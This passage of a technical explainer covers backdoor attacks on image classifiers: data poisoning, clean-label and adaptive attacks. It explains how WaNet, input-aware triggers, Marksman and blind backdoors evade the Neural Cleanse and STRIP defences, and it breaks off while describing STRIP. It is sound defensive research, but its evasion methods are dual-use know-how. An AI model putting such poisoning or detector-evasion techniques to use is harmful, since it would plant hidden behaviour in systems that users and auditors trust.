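# Why Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Spectral Signatures fail against adaptive and clean-label backdoor attacks

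## What is a backdoor attack, and when is it clean-label or adaptive?

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model handles other inputs normally. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes such as "stop sign" and "speed limit". Three well-known defences, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Spectral Signatures, appeared in 2018 and 2019. Each looks for a side effect that early backdoors had, and later attackers planted backdoors that lack it.

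"Clean-label" refers to the labels on the attacker's training examples, while an "adaptive" attack is one built to defeat a particular defence. An attack can have either property without the other, so we may learn little about adaptive attacks from a result about clean-label ones.

### From training data to a hidden rule

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture, passes them through a stack of layers, and puts out one probability for each class. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, write the output of layer $i$ as

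$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer (for the first layer, the image itself), the weights $w_i$ and biases $b_i$ are adjustable numbers, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. The image's latent representation is the output vector of a late layer, just before the final decision. In the digit classifier that Gu and colleagues used, it has 512 entries. The last step of the network turns this vector into class probabilities, and the network outputs the most probable class.

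Training sets the weights. Given $S$ images $x_i$ with labels $z_i$, the training procedure looks for the set of weights $\Theta$ that makes the total error on those images as small as possible:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

$F_\Theta$ is the network and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's probabilities move away from the label. In practice, training uses small random batches of images and adjusts the weights after each batch to lower the loss. A backdoor attack by data poisoning exploits two facts about this process. First, learning any pixel pattern that predicts the label lowers the loss, whether or not a person would think the pattern relevant. Second, the images that the network currently gets wrong change the weights most, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor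 Attacks*.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, with 50,000 training images split evenly over ten classes. Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of the training images, which is 500. (The benchmark paper *BackdoorBench* (2024) uses five poisoning levels from 0.1% to 10%, including 1%.) The attacker picks the 500 at random, stamps a 3-by-3 black-and-white square in a corner of each, covering 9 of its 1,024 pixels, and labels them all "bird". About 50 of the 500 already showed birds. The other 450 or so show trucks, frogs, ships and other subjects, and are now mislabelled. The training set then has about 5,450 images labelled "bird", roughly 9% of them stamped, and no stamped images under any other label.

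During training, the network predicts "truck" for a stamped truck because of what it has already learned about trucks. The label is "bird", so the loss is high and the image has a large effect on the weights. The network could memorise 450 exceptions one by one, but it is much easier to learn a single rule, that the stamp means "bird". This rule fits all 500 stamped images and doesn't increase the loss on the rest, because none of them has a stamp. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the patch attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 poisoned images were enough, or 0.15% of the training set, so the 500 in the example is more than the attack needs.

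Two measurements describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, the class the attacker wants. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

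where $T$ adds the trigger to an image $x$ with true label $y$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the images come. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 of them birds. The tester sets the birds aside and stamps the remaining 9,000. If the model calls 8,910 of them birds, the attack success rate is 99%. Leaving out the birds matters, because otherwise a trigger with no effect at all would score close to 10%. An attacker needs both numbers to be high, since a model with poor clean accuracy would never go into use.

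### Who trains the model

The patch attack of Gu and colleagues assumes a strong adversary, a training-control attacker. The user either pays an outside company to train a network or downloads a trained one. The malicious trainer can add poisoned samples, change the learning algorithm's settings, or write the weights by hand. The trainer's only constraints are that the user fixes the network's architecture and checks the model's accuracy on a private set of images before accepting it.

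That check gave very little protection in their experiments. On handwritten digits, they tried all 90 pairings of a source digit with a wrong target digit. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They then tested photographs of American traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. With a yellow square, the network called 90.3% of stop signs speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. The attack also worked with a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. However, with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a user who checked each class separately, rather than only the average, might have become suspicious.

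Gu and colleagues also looked inside the traffic-sign networks and found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. This was early evidence that a network can compute something specific to triggered images, which may separate their latent representations from those of clean images in the same class. Several defences rely on this separation.

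A data-only attacker has less power and can only add or alter some training examples, while somebody else trains the model honestly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that this is enough to plant a backdoor. Their attacker, such as an insider on a data-collection team, knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. They tested the attack on a face-recognition system with about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

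Chen and colleagues' best-known attack, the blended-image attack, replaces the corner patch with a faint picture laid over the whole photograph, like a watermark. With a pattern of random coloured dots as the trigger, 115 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 97.43%. Clean accuracy was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without poison. The dots are hard to see at the strength used in the training images, and the attacker can make them stronger once the model is in use. With sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned images brought the success rate above 90%.

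They also tried some simple countermeasures. Counting the images per label did not help, because the unpoisoned data were already spread very unevenly across labels. Discarding the 5% of training images farthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned images in the two attacks they tested it on. They also took a network already trained on trusted faces and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. Whether this helped depended on the trigger. With this defense, a faint cartoon needed 1,154 poisoned images to pass 90%, while the random dots needed only 11.

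The two kinds of attacker differ in whether they control training or can change only the training data, but both can use the same trigger. Gu and colleagues gave their attacker full control of training but planted their backdoors mainly by poisoning data, and Turner and colleagues later planted the same corner patch by poisoning data alone. Data-only attackers also differ in what they know. The attacker in Turner and colleagues' main experiments knows the victim's architecture and training procedure, while Chen and colleagues' attacker knows neither.

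### Wrong labels and right ones

The patch attack and the blended-image attack are both dirty-label attacks, meaning that their poisoned samples carry a wrong label. Anyone who looks at a truck labeled "bird" will see the mistake. Nobody looks at 50,000 images one by one, so the practical danger for the attacker is that a crude filter will flag suspicious images and a person will then check them.

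Turner and colleagues showed that even a crude filter can find mislabelled poisoned images. They trained a classifier on only 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a CIFAR-10 training set with 100 poisoned images among the 50,000, and ranked all the images by loss. Mislabelled images should rank high because the classifier gives their labels a low probability. The top 300 or so images included about 20 poisoned ones, whereas a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Twenty stamped images with the same obviously wrong label would reveal the attack to anyone who inspected them. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists several other tools that exploit the same mismatch between image and label.

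Turner and colleagues define a clean-label attack as one in which every poisoned sample looks correctly labelled to a human. The trigger can still be visible. A photograph of a bird with a glaring stamp in the corner is a clean-label sample if its label is "bird", while a photograph of a truck with an invisible watermark and the label "bird" is a dirty-label one. Because an inspector might notice a visible trigger, Turner and colleagues also made theirs fainter.

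Backdoor attacks are much harder when the poisoned images must keep their correct labels. When Turner and colleagues simply stamped a quarter of a target class, 1,250 images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can already recognise a stamped bird from its beak and feathers, so the loss on that image is low and learning the stamp would barely reduce it. A working clean-label attack has to make the image's own content harder to learn from, which Turner and colleagues did by altering the poisoned images slightly. With 75 such images per target class, the success rate passed 50% on half of the classes, which is a large improvement but still well short of what 75 mislabelled images achieve.

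Later papers describe the same penalty. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes existing clean-label attacks as needing more poisoned data and succeeding less often. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports success rates between 12% and 84% for an older clean-label attack with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, depending on the network and on how far the attacker may change each pixel. The gap may be closing. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label trigger computed from a fixed formula, without optimisation or access to the data, and claims that it consistently beats earlier clean-label attacks that keep their pixel changes within a set bound.

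Clean labels matter only when someone other than the attacker holds the training data. An attacker who controls training delivers a finished model, and the buyer never sees the labels, so clean labels are mainly a concern for attackers who can only tamper with the data.

### What a defender can examine

The three defences examine different things, and which of them a defender can use depends on the attacker. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) examines a finished model by searching for a small input change that would make the model assign every image to one class. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines each input while the model is in use, by overlaying other images on it and checking whether the model's prediction changes. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) uses latent representations to find poisoned samples in the training set and remove them.

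Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has no training set to filter, so they can use only Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Someone who trains on data gathered from the web could in principle use all three defences. A person checking a list of suspicious images would miss a clean-label attack because the labels are correct. None of the three defences checks labels this way, so a clean-label attack does not automatically escape them. Only experiments can show whether correct labels also remove the side effects that the defences measure.

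### Passing a defence and defeating it

An attack is adaptive if someone designed it to get past a particular defence. Some attacks that are not adaptive also get past defences.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) is an example of the latter. It set out to make poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The paper then tested Spectral Signatures on the attack, and made detection easier by telling the defence which class contained the poison. That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defence could flag 135. It flagged none of the poisoned images in most of the class pairs tested, and about half in the best case. The paper's explanation is that the poisoned and clean images were hardly separate in the network's latent representations. The attack therefore evades Spectral Signatures, although nobody had tuned it to do so.

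In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the attacker retrains the victim's model. STRIP relies only on the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how scattered they are, so the attack adds terms to the retraining objective that make this entropy similar for triggered and clean inputs. This is adaptive in the full sense because the attacker trains the model until the quantity the defender measures no longer distinguishes triggered inputs from clean ones.

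Testing a defence only against non-adaptive attacks shows how well it works against attackers who don't know about it, but once a defence is published, attackers can study it. Failing such a test is especially serious because the attack wasn't even designed to evade the defence. When a defence does stop an adaptive attack, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the attack. Gao and colleagues did test STRIP against adaptive attacks of their own. The Live Trojan paper reports that one of these attacks disguised triggered inputs but left the entropy abnormally high for all inputs, so the model still looked suspicious.

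The demand for adaptive testing comes from research on the related problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that an honestly trained model misclassifies them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published detectors against attackers who knew nothing of the detector, knew how it worked, or knew it completely. Six did much worse than their authors had believed even against attackers who knew nothing of them, and attacks tailored to each detector evaded all ten. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and circumvented six completely and one partly. They also noted the asymmetry behind such results: an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. Tramèr, Carlini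 and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose authors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen defences that they picked, often because the original authors had reused an attack tailored to some other defence.

In 2019, when the first backdoor defences were still new, Turner and colleagues remarked that it was unclear whether existing detection methods, including Neural Cleanse and Spectral Signatures, would work against adaptive adversaries. A backdoor attacker also has more room to adapt than someone who makes adversarial examples for an already fixed model, because the backdoor attacker acts before or during training and can shape the model that the defender will later examine.

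The table sorts the attacks described so far.

| Attack | Labels | Attacker | Designed against a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch, Gu and colleagues | Dirty | Training-control (others later planted it by data alone) | No |
| Blended image, Chen and colleagues | Dirty | Data-only | No |
| Label-consistent, Turner and colleagues | Clean | Data-only | Against human inspection only |
| Hidden trigger, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* | Clean | Data-only | No, but it passes Spectral Signatures in most tests |
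| Live trojan, *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* | Dirty | Training-control | Yes, STRIP |
| Checkerboard, *Checkerboard* | Clean | Data-only | No |

Only one attack in the table targets any of the three defences, and it requires control of training. None of the clean-label attacks targets them. The hardest case for a defender would be an attacker who can change only the training data, keeps the labels correct, and designs the attack to evade the defence. The attacks in the table give no direct evidence about that case.

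## How does Neural Cleanse look for a trigger, and what makes it miss one?

Neural Cleanse measures, for each class, the smallest change that makes the classifier assign all images to that class, then checks whether one class needs a suspiciously small change. If a classifier has a backdoor that targets "bird", a small stamp is enough to make it call every photograph a bird. An honestly trained classifier would do this only if each photograph were changed a great deal, covering up what is there and adding something bird-like.

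Wang and colleagues write the idea as a pair of inequalities. Let $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ be the smallest change that makes the model assign every input to class $i$, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger for the target class $t$. Then

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t} \delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The left-hand inequality holds as long as the trigger works on every input, because the trigger is then one of the changes that send every input to the target class. The right-hand inequality assumes that attackers keep their triggers small and infect few classes. Attackers have since found ways to violate both inequalities.

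The defender needs the finished model, a set of correctly labelled images and a graphics processor, but not the original training data.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

The search needs a general description of what a trigger is. Wang and colleagues use a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The pattern is a full-colour picture of the same size as the input, and the mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The triggered image $x'$ is

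$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, where it is 1 the pattern replaces it, and in between the two mix. A corner patch has a mask of 1 on a few pixels and 0 elsewhere, while a faint overlay has a small value everywhere. The fractional values also let the search adjust the mask in small steps.

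For each class $y_t$, the defender then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $A$ applies the trigger as above, $f$ gives the model's prediction, and $\ell$ is the loss with $y_t$ as the label. The second term, $|m|$, is the sum of all the mask values and measures the trigger's size. The model's weights stay fixed. $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. If it is too low, the mask grows too large, and if it is too high, the search produces a small mask that doesn't work. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the final trigger redirects more than 99% of the clean images. Later work calls this kind of search trigger inversion.

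A trigger's size in this sense doesn't measure how visible it is. On a 32-by-32 image, an overlay with a mask value of 0.1 at every pixel is hard to see but has a size of about 102, while an obvious solid 4-by-4 square has a size of only 16.

### When is a trigger suspiciously small?

The search produces one size per class, and some class always has the smallest. To judge whether it is abnormal, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). They take the median of all the sizes, work out how far each size lies from it, and take the median of those distances. One tiny trigger barely affects either median, whereas it would pull down a mean and inflate a standard deviation. With $s_i$ for the size found for class $i$, the anomaly index is

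$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(s)}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the trigger sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flag a class when its anomaly index exceeds 2 and its reconstructed trigger is smaller than the median.

The public code for Neural Cleanse comes with a backdoored traffic-sign model and the results of running the search on it. The model has 43 classes. The median size is 64.47, the scaled deviation (the whole denominator) is 13.24, and class 33 has a size of 16.12. Its index is

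$$\frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = 3.65$$

so the defence flags class 33, and no other class.

With the same median and deviation, the index falls to 2 when the trigger size reaches $64.47 - 2 \times 13.24 = 37.99$. If the search had recovered a trigger larger than about 38 for class 33, the defence would have called the model clean. The median and deviation would not have changed, because a trigger of size 38 is still below the median and farther from it than most classes' triggers are. To escape detection, the attacker would have needed to make the smallest working trigger about 2.4 times as large, or roughly 4% of a 32-by-32 image.

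Wang and colleagues say that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), an evaluation of several defences, restates this as a 95% chance that the model has a backdoor, which doesn't follow. If the sizes formed a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary classes would lie more than two deviations below the middle, or about one class in a 43-class model and 29 in a 1,283-class model. The clean models that Wang and colleagues tested had fewer such classes, so the sizes evidently don't fit a bell curve well. It is safest to treat the threshold of 2 as a rule of thumb that worked in their experiments.

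### What the original tests found

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models. They trained four themselves, using a white square over about 1% of the image as the trigger. One read handwritten digits, one recognised German traffic signs, and two recognised faces, of 65 and 1,283 people. The other two were face-recognition models with 2,622 classes, which came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack. In that attack, the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons strongly, then retrains the model to connect those neurons to the target class. The triggers in these two models covered 7% of the image. In all six cases the attacker controlled training and used wrong labels, and none of the attacks was designed to evade Neural Cleanse.

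Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every matching clean model stayed below 2. The defender got the same result when searching with half of the test images instead of the training images. The defence also flagged 23 classes without a backdoor in the 1,283-person model and one in a Trojan Attack model. Wang and colleagues consider this a minor problem because repairing those classes as well reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

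Searching for a trigger in every class is slow when a model has many classes. The search took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor for the 1,283-person model, and Wang and colleagues estimate it would take up to 17 days for the most complex models. Their shortcut stops each search after about ten steps, then completes it only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones. This cut the time to 1.3 hours and changed the index only from 3.91 to 3.92.

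The recovered triggers did not always resemble the planted ones.

| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the white square. In the Trojan Attack models, it appeared somewhere else, looked different, and was six to eleven times smaller than the original. These models evidently responded to patterns that the attacker never used. This makes detection easier, because the search only has to find the smallest pattern that works, but it makes the model harder to repair.

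### Filtering, pruning and unlearning

Wang and colleagues offer the defender three ways to use a recovered trigger. All three depend on how well it substitutes for the real one.

Neural Cleanse's filter blocks inputs that appear to contain the trigger while the model is in use. To build it, the defender stamps the recovered trigger on clean images and finds the neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activation increases most compared with the unstamped images. The top 1% of neurons are enough to represent the backdoor. The filter rejects any input that activates those neurons above a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered inputs for the white-square backdoors, but 4.3% and 28.5% for the two Trojan Attack models.

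Pruning switches off the same neurons permanently, starting with the ones that react most to the recovered trigger. In the traffic-sign model, switching off 30% of the layer's neurons brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The results depend heavily on which layer is pruned. In the 1,283-person model, pruning the second-to-last layer reduced clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked for all four white-square models and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.8%.

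On the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the success rate of the recovered trigger to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the pruned model with the recovered trigger would have thought the repair had mostly worked. Tan and Shokri later built an attack that defeats the pruning stage, but they did not test whether it evades detection.

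Unlearning worked best, in which the defender takes a tenth of the clean training data, stamps the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model on this sample for one more pass. The attack success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six models. For traffic signs it fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, but accuracy also fell by 3.6 points, the largest loss among the six models. Removing the white-square backdoors required the recovered trigger, since the same extra training on clean images alone left their success rates above 93%. For the Trojan Attack models, training on clean images alone lowered the rates to 10.9% and 0%.

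### Large and spread-out triggers

The procedure depends on the trigger being small. Wang and colleagues tested this by enlarging the white square in the traffic-sign model. Detection worked up to 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, and failed beyond that. The limit was 18% of the image in the digit model and 39% in the 1,283-person model. They attribute the difference to the number of classes. When there are more classes, it takes a larger change to move inputs into an ordinary class, so a larger trigger can still be small enough by comparison to detect.

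The figure of 38 pixels from the worked example limits the size of the recovered trigger, not the attacker's original, so it is consistent with these limits even though a 14-by-14 square covers 196 pixels. A model that has learned to react to a large white square will often react to part of one, and the search finds that part. An attacker therefore can't rely on a large trigger alone to avoid detection.

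*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), in which the attacker edits a model's weights directly instead of poisoning data, reports two simple adaptive ways to evade Neural Cleanse on handwritten digits. The attacker can enlarge the trigger or accept an attack success rate 10 to 30% lower. The lower success rate probably helps because the search has to find a trigger that redirects more than 99% of images. If the attacker's trigger works on only 80%, the search has to enlarge the mask until it catches the rest, which makes the target class look more ordinary.

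Spreading a trigger thinly over the image is a less reliable way to evade Neural Cleanse. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, made triggers that people would find hard to notice, including some that change many pixels by small amounts. They tested three such triggers on the traffic-sign data, each designed to work on images of every class. Neural Cleanse's search could still find the shortcut the model had learned, and it flagged the true target class all three times. In two of the tests, it also flagged one innocent class.

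### Triggers that work on only some classes

A source-specific trigger works only on images from certain classes. It might make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. Neural Cleanse's standard search looks for a change that redirects images of every class, which the attacker's trigger can't do. Redirecting the other classes still takes a large change, so the change found for the target class is not unusually small.

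After Neural Cleanse caught their three triggers, Li and colleagues retrained the models so that each trigger redirected images only from class 4 to class 7. They also added a fourth attack, which hides a line of text in the lowest bits of the pixel values. The attacks succeeded between 94% and 97% of the time. Neural Cleanse did not flag class 7 in any of the four models, but it flagged two or three other classes in each. This would have warned a defender that the model might be unsafe, but repairing the flagged classes would probably have left the backdoor in place. Without a clean model for comparison, it is also hard to know whether the backdoor caused the warning. In the same series of tests, Neural Cleanse flagged two non-target classes alongside the target in a model with a plain 4-by-4 square trigger.

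Wang and colleagues anticipated source-specific triggers and proposed running a separate search for every pair of source and target class. This worked on a digit model with one infected pair, but it takes much more computation. A model with 43 classes needs 1,806 searches instead of 43, a 42-fold increase. For the 1,283-person model, searching every pair would take about nine months at the original speed per search. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer method could reduce the increase in computation to a factor of $\log N$ for $N$ classes, but they left testing it to later work. The pairwise search also covers only triggers tied to a class, and an attacker can instead tie each trigger to a single image.

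### A different trigger for every image

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) describe the use of one trigger for all images as the weak point of existing attacks. Their attack instead uses a second neural network to generate a trigger for each image that is meant to work only on that image. The attacker trains this network together with the classifier, mislabeling the poisoned images as a single target class.

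Even if the attacker varies the triggers, the classifier might learn a feature they share. To prevent this, the attacker also trains it on correctly labeled images that carry a trigger made for a different image. The classifier then learns to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time, and the model classified 94.7% of clean images correctly. When an image carried another image's trigger, the model still classified it correctly 88.2% of the time. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below 2 on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and traffic signs.

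Nguyen and Tran then retrained the CIFAR-10 model without the images with mismatched triggers. Its clean accuracy and attack success rate were about as good as before, but almost any trigger now worked on any image, and the anomaly index rose to 9.43. Neural Cleanse easily caught this model, whose triggers still varied but could be reused across images. Since only that training step had changed, this is unusually good evidence that the defence fails when triggers can't be reused.

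### Triggers that are not patches

Image warping does not fit the formula Neural Cleanse uses to apply a trigger. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends each image very slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. A warp moves existing pixels, so the new colour at each point depends on the image, and no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce the effect. To find such triggers, later inversion methods search over more kinds of change.

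This mismatch alone did not defeat Neural Cleanse. When Nguyen and Tran trained a model on warped images in the usual way, the attack worked, but the defence caught it. The search recovered a trigger made of scattered points. The model had learned small pixel-level traces that the warp leaves behind rather than the warp itself, and a mask and pattern can imitate those traces.

To evade Neural Cleanse, the attacker must also train the model on correctly labelled images bent by random warps, so that it learns to respond only to the one chosen warp. With this step, WaNet passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets in the paper. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, its anomaly index was lower than a clean model's. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.6% and clean accuracy was 94.2%. WaNet's final form is adaptive because this step was added after a failed test against Neural Cleanse. The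 attacker again controls training and gives wrong labels to images with the chosen warp.

WaNet and the input-aware attack evade Neural Cleanse in the same way. Under ordinary training, the model learns a cruder rule than the attacker intended, and Neural Cleanse's search finds that rule. Both attacks prevent this by also training the model on correctly labeled images that contain almost the right trigger, until the cruder rule no longer works.

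### Many target classes

The anomaly index compares classes with one another, so it works only if most of them are clean. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume this, arguing that an attacker who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to plant many backdoors in one model.

A made-up example with ten classes shows how the comparison breaks down. Suppose the sizes in a clean model run from 50 to 86 in steps of 4, and that infecting a class reduces its size to 16. If the attacker infects only the class with the largest size, the median is 64, the scaled deviation is 14.8 and the infected class has an index of 3.2. Infecting the top four classes instead lowers the median to 52 and raises the scaled deviation to 23.7. Each infected class then has an index of only 1.5 and no longer stands out, even though its trigger is just as small.

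The experiments of Wang and colleagues follow this pattern. Neural Cleanse could detect up to 3 infected classes out of 10 in the digit model, 24 out of 65 in the smaller face model and 375 out of 1,283 in the larger one. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes were infected. The search still worked, and every infected class still had a smaller trigger than every clean one. Someone who looked at the recovered triggers could have spotted the infected classes, and a cautious defender could apply unlearning to all classes without waiting for a flag. When all 43 classes of a traffic-sign model were infected, unlearning on every class reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

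Using several triggers for the same target class is less effective for the attacker. Wang and colleagues used nine white squares in different positions as triggers for one class. Each round of detection and repair found only one trigger, but after three rounds all nine had success rates below 5%.

*Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) makes every class a target. The attacker chooses a class when using the backdoor, and a trained network generates a faint trigger that makes the backdoored model assign the given image to that class. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on essentially all CIFAR-10 images and on 99.9% of images in a 200-class dataset. Using a separate patch for each class succeeded on only 48.7% and 0.3%, respectively.

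The anomaly index for Marksman stayed below 2 on all four datasets tested. Since every class is infected, none should look unusual next to the others. But the triggers also differ from image to image, and the training objective favors patterns that spread over the whole picture. Three of Neural Cleanse's assumptions therefore fail together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Doan and colleagues wanted a more flexible backdoor and did not design it against Neural Cleanse. Unlearning for all classes might not help either, because it needs recovered triggers that resemble the real ones.

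The attacker in the main Marksman experiments has full access to the model and gives poisoned images wrong labels. Doan and colleagues also used a finished trigger network to poison a dataset, then trained a new classifier on that dataset from scratch. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time, so an attacker who controls only the training data could plant this backdoor. They report no Neural Cleanse result for these new classifiers.

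Even a few target classes can be enough to evade Neural Cleanse when a model has only ten classes. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) hides triggers in the colour channels of an image and, unlike most papers, reports its anomaly indices. On CIFAR-10, a clean model scored 1.32. A model with several triggers and several target classes scored 1.65, and one with several triggers for a single class scored 0.81. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to flag the model at 0.81 would also flag the clean one.

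### Attacking the search directly

Neural Cleanse can also miss a trigger because its optimisation fails. Several people who ran the public code with unsuitable settings got poor detection. Researchers also set up the search in different ways. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight on mask size until the trigger works on more than 99% of images. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attack on image encoders, uses Neural Cleanse as a test but keeps that weight fixed and adds a penalty for ragged masks. With a fixed weight, the search might produce a small mask that fails to redirect the images. Indices from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a more careful search could detect an attack that evades another version.

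An attacker can also train the model to resist the search. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, consider someone who tampers with the code that computes the training loss but never sees the data or the finished model. The altered code creates triggered images with wrong labels during training and minimises

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\, \ell_m + \alpha_1\, \ell_{m^*} + \alpha_2\, \ell_{ev}$$

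where $\ell_m$ is the loss on the ordinary task, $\ell_{m^*}$ is the loss on the backdoor, and $\ell_{ev}$ is a penalty for behaviour that a defence would notice. The code works out the weights $\alpha$ as training proceeds. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that such a penalty lets the attacker evade every type of defence then known, including searches for a trigger by changing the input. As in the Live Trojan attack on STRIP, the training process itself looks for a model that passes. This is the most general threat to Neural Cleanse, but it requires a hand in the training objective.

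That requirement, or something close to it, applies to most of the evidence against Neural Cleanse. In every attack in the table below, the attacker controlled training or edited the weights. These attacks show that an outside trainer can deliver a backdoored model that passes inspection. None of them is a clean-label attack, because the handcrafted backdoors involve no poisoned training data and all the others give poisoned images wrong labels. Evidence about clean-label attacks has to come from other work, such as Narcissus.

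| Attack | Assumption it breaks | Result against Neural Cleanse | Designed against Neural Cleanse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged white square, Wang and colleagues | Small trigger | Index below 2 for traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels | Yes, as the authors' own test |
| *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Small trigger, or one that nearly always works | Passes on digits | Yes, through the choice of settings |
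| Single source class, Li and colleagues | Works on every class | Flags the wrong classes | Partly: three of the four attacks were narrowed after detection |
| Input-aware, Nguyen and Tran | Same trigger for all images | Index below 2, but 9.43 when triggers are reusable | Yes, against the fixed-trigger assumption |
| WaNet, Nguyen and Tran | Trigger is a mask and pattern | Index below 2, but caught without the extra training step | Yes, through the extra training step |
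| Marksman, Doan and colleagues | Few target classes, and others | Index below 2 on four datasets | No |
| Blind backdoor, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | The search can find the trigger | Reported to evade | Yes, through a term in the training loss |

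## How does STRIP test an incoming input, and what makes it miss a trigger?

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", checks inputs one at a time as they arrive, whereas Neural Cleanse inspects a finished model. An ordinary backdoor is useful to an attacker because its trigger works on any image, and Gao and colleagues designed STRIP around that property. If a stamp makes the model classify every photograph as a bird, the model should still predict "bird" when someone lays another photograph over the stamped one.

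The defender needs a small set of clean images and the model's output probabilities, but not the weights, the training data or any example of the trigger.

### Blending the input with clean images

For each incoming image $x$, STRIP draws $N$ clean images at random and superimposes each of them on a copy of $x$. The model then classifies all $N$ blends. If it gives blend $n$ the probabilities $y_{n,1}, \dots, y_{n,M}$ over $M$ classes, the entropy of that prediction is

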